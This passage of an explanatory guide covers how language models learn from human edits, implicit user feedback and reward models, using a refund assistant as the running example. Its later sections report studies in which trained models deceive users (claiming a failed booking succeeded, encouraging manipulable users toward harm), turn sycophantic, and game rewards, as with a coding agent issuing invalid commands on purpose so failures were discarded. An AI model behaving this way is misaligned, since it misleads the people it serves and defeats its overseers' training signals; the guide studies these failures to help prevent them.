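Galatolo and Beloucif compared this method with training directly on the same 500 human labels. The probe's version won more often for four of the five models, by margins ranging from 38.0% to 37.6% up to 47% to 29%, with the remaining comparisons tied. They report that direct training overtakes the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, although for one model it was already ahead at 1,000. A language model judged nearly all the comparisons, but a small test with human judges gave results in the same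 direction.

The method may need a model with little preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif found that, for preferences collected from a diverse group of people, preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations in a pretrained model. The difference was much smaller or absent in the standard fine-tuned version. If the manager's taste is unusual, the firm should try the probe on an openly available pretrained model, since the probe needs access to activations anyway.

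The manager's 600 training comparisons would be enough for a trial. The firm should first check the probe against her 300 test pairs, as it would check a judge model.

### When a correction spreads too far

After reading a rambling delivery update, the manager tells the assistant to "be briefer". The next day the assistant refuses a refund in two lines and gives no reason. This is over-generalisation, or applying a correction to cases it was not meant for. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they used one description of the user's preferences for every kind of document. The summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than those from a system that had learned nothing.

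Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed a method called C3PO to limit a correction to the right cases. It starts from one sentence of feedback and needs no further human input. GPT-4 writes prompts where the feedback applies and others that look similar but where it doesn't. Unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. For "be briefer in delivery updates", the prompts might be:

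| Type of prompt | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Where is my bookcase?" | To prefer a shortened reply to its original one |
| Near scope | "My bookcase came late. Can I have compensation?" | To keep its original reply |
| Out of scope | "How do I oil an oak table?" | To keep its original reply |

The model writes the original replies itself, and revises the in-scope ones to follow the feedback. Training then minimises:

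DPO penalty on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × imitation penalty on out-of-scope replies + λ₂ × imitation penalty on near-scope replies

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly training protects the replies that should stay the same.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (at most 1) and how much its behaviour changed elsewhere (ideally 0). GPT-4 did most of the scoring. Putting the feedback in the prompt scored 0.68 and 0.50, even with an instruction to use it only where relevant. C3PO scored 0.56 and 0.15, so the model followed the feedback a little less well but changed far less elsewhere. DPO on the in-scope pairs alone scored 0.33 and 0.52, which shows how much the protected replies matter.

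People give more than one correction, and they could interfere with each other. In a small test on ten pairs of corrections, Stephan and colleagues trained the model on each correction separately and then added the two sets of parameter changes. The combined model followed both corrections about as well as each separate model had followed its own. The manager might make dozens of corrections, which would be a much harder test.

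*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) has a similar aim and treats each preference as a targeted change to the model that should leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. However, its benchmark tests whether a model remembers and uses facts about a person, which are easier to state than a tone of voice.

A current model would probably judge where a correction applies better than the small model used in these experiments did. The firm can start by having the manager say where each correction applies, then check a few replies where it shouldn't apply.

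### One free hour with the manager

In an hour the manager could make 30 comparisons, which is too few to train a reward model or a useful probe. She would do better to spend the time on edits. With invented timings, the hour could go like this:

1. For 40 minutes, she edits eight refund drafts about different kinds of dispute. She keeps working on each one until she would be happy to send it.
2. For 10 minutes, she adds a sentence to each edit saying what was wrong and which cases the correction applies to. As with her written criteria, the reasons come after the choices.
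3. For the last 10 minutes, she answers a model's questions about disputes that the eight drafts didn't cover.

The firm should first put the edited replies and her notes in the assistant's prompt, which takes minutes and is easy to undo. If the assistant still falls back on stock phrases, DITTO is worth trying. To test either change, she can compare the old and new assistants' replies to 20 fresh complaints without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good, the new one would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. She should also check that a few delivery and warranty replies haven't got worse.

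Ten edited replies take her about 50 minutes, and a hundred comparisons take more than three hours. The edits are probably more useful if she wouldn't send any of the assistant's current drafts. They are also a good choice if the same fault keeps appearing, since a few examples may fix it.

Once the drafts are good, a hundred comparisons may help more than ten edits, because she can recognise a kinder refusal more easily than she can write one. They can also include several examples of each of 30 kinds of dispute, which ten edits can't cover. She should therefore edit first, then compare the improved assistant's replies.

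## Learning from ordinary use after release

Once the furniture firm's assistant is answering customers, some react to its replies without being asked. One thanks it, another writes "that's not what I asked", and a third sends the same question again in capitals. Such signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction are called implicit user feedback. The firm gets this feedback without paying for it, and it keeps arriving as the assistant and its customers change. But unlike the manager who edited the assistant's drafts, customers aren't trying to teach it, and they may not want what she wants. For example, a customer would probably be happy to get a refund the firm doesn't owe.

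### What each reaction reveals

These are the main signals, roughly from the least informative to the most:

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor or eye movement | How much of the reply someone read | People also linger over confusing replies |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked the reply | Few people click, and a click gives no reason |
| Accepting a suggested text | The suggestion was good enough to use | People accept things they haven't checked |
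| Repeating a request unchanged | The reply probably failed | Nothing shows why it failed |
| Rephrasing a request | What the reply missed | The person may have changed their mind |
| Complaining and giving a correction | What was wrong and how to fix it | The person may be mistaken |

People criticise chatbot responses far more often than they praise them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users retried a request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest opened a conversation or moved on to a new request. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

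These counts rely on a model's reading of people's intentions, which is often wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, against their own reading of 109 conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may advance the task instead of correcting the reply. For example, if the assistant offers a new table leg and the customer asks when it will arrive, the offer was probably fine.

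### Rewriting a reply to suit the person who complained

Jin and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, developed two ways to train on such conversations, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The first uses the follow-up to improve the reply:

1. A language model reads a user's past conversations and summarises their tastes in a persona, such as "likes numbers and concrete evidence".
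2. When the user retries with feedback, the model rewrites its previous reply to take the feedback into account.
3. A reward model scores the original and the rewrite with the persona in view. Developers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and then remove other low-quality examples.
4. Developers use DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the persona in the prompt.

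The second version is for requests that nobody followed up. The model writes 64 replies, and the reward model scores each one against the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The judge read each user's earlier conversations and estimated which reply that user would rate higher:

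| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New replies written without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Replies rewritten using the feedback | 52.0% |
| Best and worst replies, ignoring the persona | 47.9% |
| Best and worst replies, using the persona | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training that didn't use the users' feedback or personas. The feedback added 5.7 points, and the personas added 3.4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of general chat, rewriting replies with the feedback scored 35.2%, and writing new replies without it scored 34.7%. The feedback seems to have taught the model more about these users' tastes than about how to answer other people.

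Ten people each judged 50 replies and preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time. This is evidence for the overall gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

Training on rewrites raised the score by 23.4 points with the filter in step 3, but by only 2.5 points without it. So the conversations were useful mainly after a reward model had filtered them, and a firm that wants to copy the method needs a reward model it trusts.

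To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama write new replies to fit them. Some of the users' complaints may therefore be about faults that the new replies don't have.

In a further experiment on mathematics, the researchers added simulated user comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", to 10,000 wrong solutions. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But each comment pointed to a step that people had already marked as wrong, so the feedback was more reliable than most real users would give.

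### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-ups without rewriting anything or using a reward model. The method, developed mainly at ETH Zurich, is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to imitate itself under better conditions. Here the better condition is knowing what the user will say next:

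1. The model answers a request, and the user sends another message.
2. Developers add that message to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The same model recalculates the probability of every token in the reply it has already written.
4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

The size of each adjustment depends on this value:

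value of a token = log( probability with the follow-up / probability without it )

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first few tokens might look like this:

| Token in the reply | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Value |
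|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because it is where the reply went beyond one word. After "YES, ", "water" is a fairly natural continuation even for a model given the complaint, so the value for "water" is much closer to zero. A thumbs down would have marked the whole reply as bad, including the correct answer. After training, the model is more likely to stop at "YES" when the next person asks for one word, without first needing a complaint.

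An unrelated follow-up should change very little. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations. They tried a curated set, which came from the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback, and a random set. The original replies came from older OpenAI models, so Qwen was learning from reactions to another model's mistakes. These are its test scores:

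| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but random conversations did encouragingly little damage. Results varied between models. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general chat but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard requests. The method works only if the model can infer what the follow-up implies, which smaller models may do less reliably.

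The results for adapting to one person look far more impressive, but they come from simulated users. One language model played a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners, and the same model judged the summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted.

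Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model to increase the satisfaction of the user who replied. This is a problem for the furniture firm, which wants replies that its manager approves of. If customers often argue for refunds they aren't owed, the method could train the assistant to give in. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards bad behaviour.

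### When complaints make the model worse

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about training on follow-ups. They took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better ones, either from the request alone or with the reply and complaint in view. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the results. These are the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, using WildChat conversations:

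| Training data | Short test questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where users had complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies where users had complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the model its best score on short questions but its worst on complex requests, where it did worse than with no training. The other model, Mistral-7B, also did best on short questions with the complaints, but scored 31.8 on complex requests, against 56.2 after training on random ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people state complex requests more fully. A model trained to infer unstated wishes may then follow the stated ones less closely.

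A developer who rewards every reply that users praise will also reward some that the model should have refused to write. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random requests, both in WildChat and in a collection where people go to test models. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found that users often praised the model for complying with improper requests. In the second collection, many users were encouraging it to break its safety rules. Praise isn't always a bad sign, though, because the WildChat requests that led to it were also the clearest and most demanding on average.

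Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the evaluations are at fault. They planted errors in good replies, such as leaving out the part of a database command that limits what it deletes, and had two models revise the replies with and without feedback about the error. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without, and the smaller one fixed 78% and 43%. When the feedback came from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems with it and 70% without, and the smaller one resolved 53% and 26%.

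In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves.

This is a good reason to distrust judge models here, but it only partly answers Liu and colleagues. The experiment used another model to judge whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations that model's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The experiment also tested revised replies rather than models trained on them, so it doesn't explain why training on complaints helped with short questions but hurt with complex ones.

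### Learning only the parts that apply to others

Part of the trouble may be that many complaints concern only the person who made them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the first recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should affect the answer for everyone who asked the same question.

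*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each follow-up message into parts and trains on them differently. For example, a customer might ask how to repair her table and then write, "It's oak, as I said. Could you explain it like a recipe? And where's my lamp?"

- **The oak** is a "Fix", because any proper answer to her original request had to take it into account. The model learns to do this by default, using self-distillation.
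- **The recipe style** is a "Spec", because it suits this customer but a good answer could do without it. A separate add-on learns when such a refinement is worth making.
- **The lamp** is a "Null", because it has nothing to do with the repair. The model learns nothing from it.

The trained model first writes an ordinary reply to a user's request. The add-on then reads both and either leaves the reply alone or describes what to change. Without training examples of good replies to leave alone, accuracy on a test of precise instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

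With simulated feedback, selective training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole follow-ups raised it to 49.6. Real feedback brought smaller gains for a different model, Ministral 3 14B, which improved by 3.8 points on precise instructions and 2.5 on general chat but hardly changed on knowledge and reasoning.

Li and colleagues found one likely reason for the difference. They called feedback fully usable if it was relevant and specific, and showed what was wrong and what to do about it. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, but real users did so on only 50.4%. The gap remained when the researchers compared similar kinds of task. A method that has worked only with simulated users may therefore do much worse with real users.

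### Learning from people who write nothing

Most satisfied users leave without sending a follow-up message that could serve as feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether reading behaviour could be used instead. They recorded 59 paid workers reading replies from language models. About every tenth of a second, a website logged the cursor's position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking. The workers also chose between pairs of replies.

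Reward models that used only the text predicted about 55% of 695 such choices correctly, while a model that also used reading behaviour predicted 64%. Cursor movement mattered more than gaze, since accuracy fell to 61% without cursor data but only to 63% without gaze data. People tended to read further into replies they liked, and they had to move the cursor to scroll through long ones.

Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another model scored their replies on a 10-point scale. Training on predictions made from text alone improved replies by 0.12 points, and adding cursor data increased the gain to 0.35. Adding gaze data as well reduced it to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is imprecise.

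The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement included. The workers also knew they had to pick a winner, which may have made them read more carefully than a customer who wants a delivery date.

Accepting or ignoring a suggestion is easier to interpret, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained on it at a large scale. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

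expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The actual reward is more complicated and also takes the suggestion's size into account.

Cursor's code-suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor can release a new version, collect reactions to it and be ready to train again within two hours, so it always trains on reactions to the current model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before.

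The furniture firm could do something similar by having the assistant draft replies for its staff to send. It would need to watch for staff who send mediocre drafts because they're in a hurry.

### Training a model to please

All of these signals measure whether someone was content at the time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot to earn heart reactions. The company fitted a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

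The replies also became more "positive and bubbly", and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped with this, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

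On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had a more serious version of the problem. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

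Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI thus repeated the mistake it had made in training by treating users' approval as proof of quality.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its expert testers, and consider an extra trial with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if users in a trial liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help when people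 come to regret advice they liked at first, but not when they never find out it was bad.

### When the user can't see the mistake

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and the model learned to deceive them. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

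In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to manipulate and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else good advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

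The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the safety test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

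The researchers simulated these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how often this would happen with real customers. But they make average satisfaction hard to rely on, because a model can treat a few people very badly without lowering the average.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.1% less often.

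The agent also found ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The company fixed both problems by changing what it rewarded. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done.

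Users' reactions can plausibly show whether code works, since a programmer soon notices if it doesn't run. But a furniture firm's customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may click thumbs up at once and find out a week later that it wasn't. The firm should check such statements against its payment records and ignore any reaction to a false one. It should also wait until a complaint has been settled before treating a happy reply as a success.

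### Consent and the people who stay silent

WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, but the firm's customers only wanted help with their furniture. If the firm plans to train on their messages, it should tell them and let them refuse without affecting how it handles their complaint. It should also remove personal details before training, as it would before showing the messages to contractors, because a trained model could repeat those details to someone else.

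Cursor and eye tracking need more care, since people may not realise that they are providing data. The workers in the reading experiment had agreed to the recording, and the website stored no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without asking. A small improvement in prediction hardly justifies a furniture firm tracking its customers' eyes through a webcam.

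Few users give feedback, and those who do may differ from the rest. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users click thumbs up or down. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Suppose 900 of the firm's customers prefer brisk replies and 100 prefer chatty ones. If 1% of the first group click to show their preference and 20% of the second group do, the firm receives 9 clicks for brisk replies and 20 for chatty ones. It would conclude that 69% of its customers prefer chatty replies, when only 10% do. Collecting more clicks would not correct this, but asking a random sample of customers would, if most of them answered.

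Having many different users helps too. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations with 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from 10 people, and the first model did better. The firm should therefore limit how many examples it takes from each customer, especially customers who write every day.

For refund replies, the firm should use customers' reactions mainly to find cases for the manager to judge. If it receives 3,000 customer messages a month and they resemble WildChat's, about 800 will repeat a request and include feedback, and perhaps half of those will be usable. The assistant can rewrite each reply, and the manager can choose between the original and the rewrite without knowing which is which. Judging all 400 pairs would take her about 13 hours at two minutes each, so she might start with a random 100 and check how often she agrees with the customer.

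## Checking what the model learned

Suppose training raises the assistant's average reward score on refund complaints from 1.0 to 2.5. The assistant now writes replies that the reward model scores higher, but the manager may not like them any better. Neither a program nor her written criteria can determine whether she does, so the only way to test it is to show her, or someone who shares her standards, replies that nobody has judged before.

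The figures that developers watch during training can't replace that test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward and KL divergence can look good while quality falls, and that only a separate evaluation shows the decline, which teams often skip or leave until the end. General benchmarks can miss this decline too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, some models that had learned to exploit a rubric scored almost as well as before on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat.

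### How far to train

Measuring over-optimisation precisely with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated judge instead:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, so its scores counted as the truth.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher.
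3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Both ways, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

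best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β · log d)

The number α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Each method has its own values. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling would go like this:

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
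| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

At a distance of 4, the whole gain would be gone, although the proxy's score would still be rising.

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. The furniture firm's 3,600 training comparisons would be just above the 2,000 threshold, though current reward models start from much better language models and may need fewer.

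Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A model can also get worse while it is still close to the starting model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, when its KL divergence was still below 0.01.

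Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise for a given number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, then:

best achievable gain ∝ √( the smaller of log M and K )

Allowing much more drift than log M therefore adds risk without benefit. The formula also implies that extra comparisons bring small returns, since going from 3,000 to 30,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 13%. The pattern fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. However, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and the judge was again a large reward model. The formula is therefore better used as a rough guide than as an exact setting.

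*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that real quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which mistakes the reward model makes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

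A firm can get some warning before it trains. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, have people rate a few hundred outputs at least twice each, and compare the ratings with the reward model's scores. They then predict:

gain in human ratings = A · d + B · d²

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula. A is high if people give high ratings to the outputs that the reward model scores highly, and a negative B means the benefit is already levelling off. The forecast covers only very light optimisation, and in a small test with DPO the real gain was about half the idealised one. It can still be used to reject a bad reward model with little effort, because there is no point in training if A is close to zero.

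### When the score rises and the replies get worse

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for two tasks where quality is hard to define. One model wrote a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and the other wrote short stories, using one based on readers' preferences. In both cases the reward kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell:

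| Training | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with added penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge who sees one pair at a time may never object, and the habit is obvious only to someone who reads many replies in a row.

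The penalties came from a language model that read 32 recent replies every five steps and looked for habits that training was reinforcing. It could add one penalty each time, and each penalty a reply triggered lowered that reply's score by 0.5 points. The penalties delayed and reduced the decline. Retraining the reward model on the habits the language model had found didn't stop the policy from exploiting it.

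In *Better Call Reward*, training made a legal model get 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously got right, and fixed only 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The researchers could measure the drop in accuracy because legal questions have right answers. A refund assistant could get worse in the same way without any accuracy figure to show it.

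Some parts of a refund reply do have right answers, such as the date and the amount, and these may be worth using in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy eventually collapsed when a model's own evaluations supplied the reward, but that including known answers in 1% to 10% of prompts prevented this. We don't know whether a few checkable facts would also protect a quality like tone.

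### Recovering the objectives from a training run

Reading replies reveals only the habits that someone happens to notice. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a more systematic method called Obj-Disco. It describes a reward signal as a short, weighted list of objectives in plain words. Developers need the reward scores and versions of the model saved throughout training:

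1. The system looks for prompts where the objectives on its list so far explain the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the replies to those prompts changed from version to version, and suggests what training was encouraging, such as "increase response length".
3. A judge model scores replies on each suggestion. The system picks the suggestion that most improves its prediction of the reward.
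4. The system rejects that suggestion if other judge models, given only the description, score the replies differently. It also rejects it if the scores don't follow a regular trend over training.
5. It repeats the process until it has tried to fill the list, then selects a few varied examples to illustrate each objective.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the list of objectives included clear and specific advice (weight 0.35), longer replies (0.27) and more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts (0.08). The analysis found an undesirable objective in 59% of 34 runs. Showing a language model a sample of replies and asking it for the objectives never revealed one. A single run could miss a problem, but if runs are independent, three would find it 93% of the time.

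To check the lists, they trained new models on the recovered objectives alone. These models earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly. That figure overstates how much was recovered, because it includes reward the model would have earned without training. If the untrained model already earned 70% as much, reaching 90% would mean recovering only two thirds of the improvement. People who used the examples to choose among four possible objectives picked the right one only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The firm should therefore treat the list as hypotheses to test.

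### Finding hidden preferences in the comparisons

Developers can look for trouble before training by examining the comparisons themselves. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

1. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features.
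2. A language model reads pairs where a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks whether the name fits 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose names don't.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a reply, after allowing for length.

The features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict across seven datasets. They also showed that preferences conflict between datasets. Jokes and informal language helped a reply on Reddit, but labellers in other projects marked them down. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the rejected refusals were often appropriate. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these comparisons and retrained a reward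 model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would get 25%, and its other scores barely changed.

Some preferences in the data arise from the choice of prompts. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability made a reply 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred, although three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on this data might learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant, such as when a customer asks whether a table's wood comes from a managed forest.

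The first two steps need no labels, so the firm can run them before it pays anyone and look for gaps in the pairs. If both replies in every pair apologise, for instance, judgements won't show whether the manager wants an apology. With only a few thousand pairs, the autoencoder may find little, and someone may have to read a sample instead.

### Length and formatting

Length and layout should be checked separately because a model can easily change them and they often correlate with quality. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 points, even after controlling for length. People also differ about layout. In another dataset, most labellers preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

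In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length during training changed the results but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and smaller models relied on length more. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, raised the best AUC from below 0.74 to 0.84 by giving reward models four extra measurements, including length and whether the reply was a refusal. However, a reward model that predicts people's choices well can still teach a policy to ramble.

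To test whether its reward model favours longer replies, the firm can take 50 good refund replies, add two sentences of padding to each and score both versions. If the padded version usually scores higher, the model is rewarding length. The firm can run the same check on other features by turning paragraphs into bullet points or adding a second apology.

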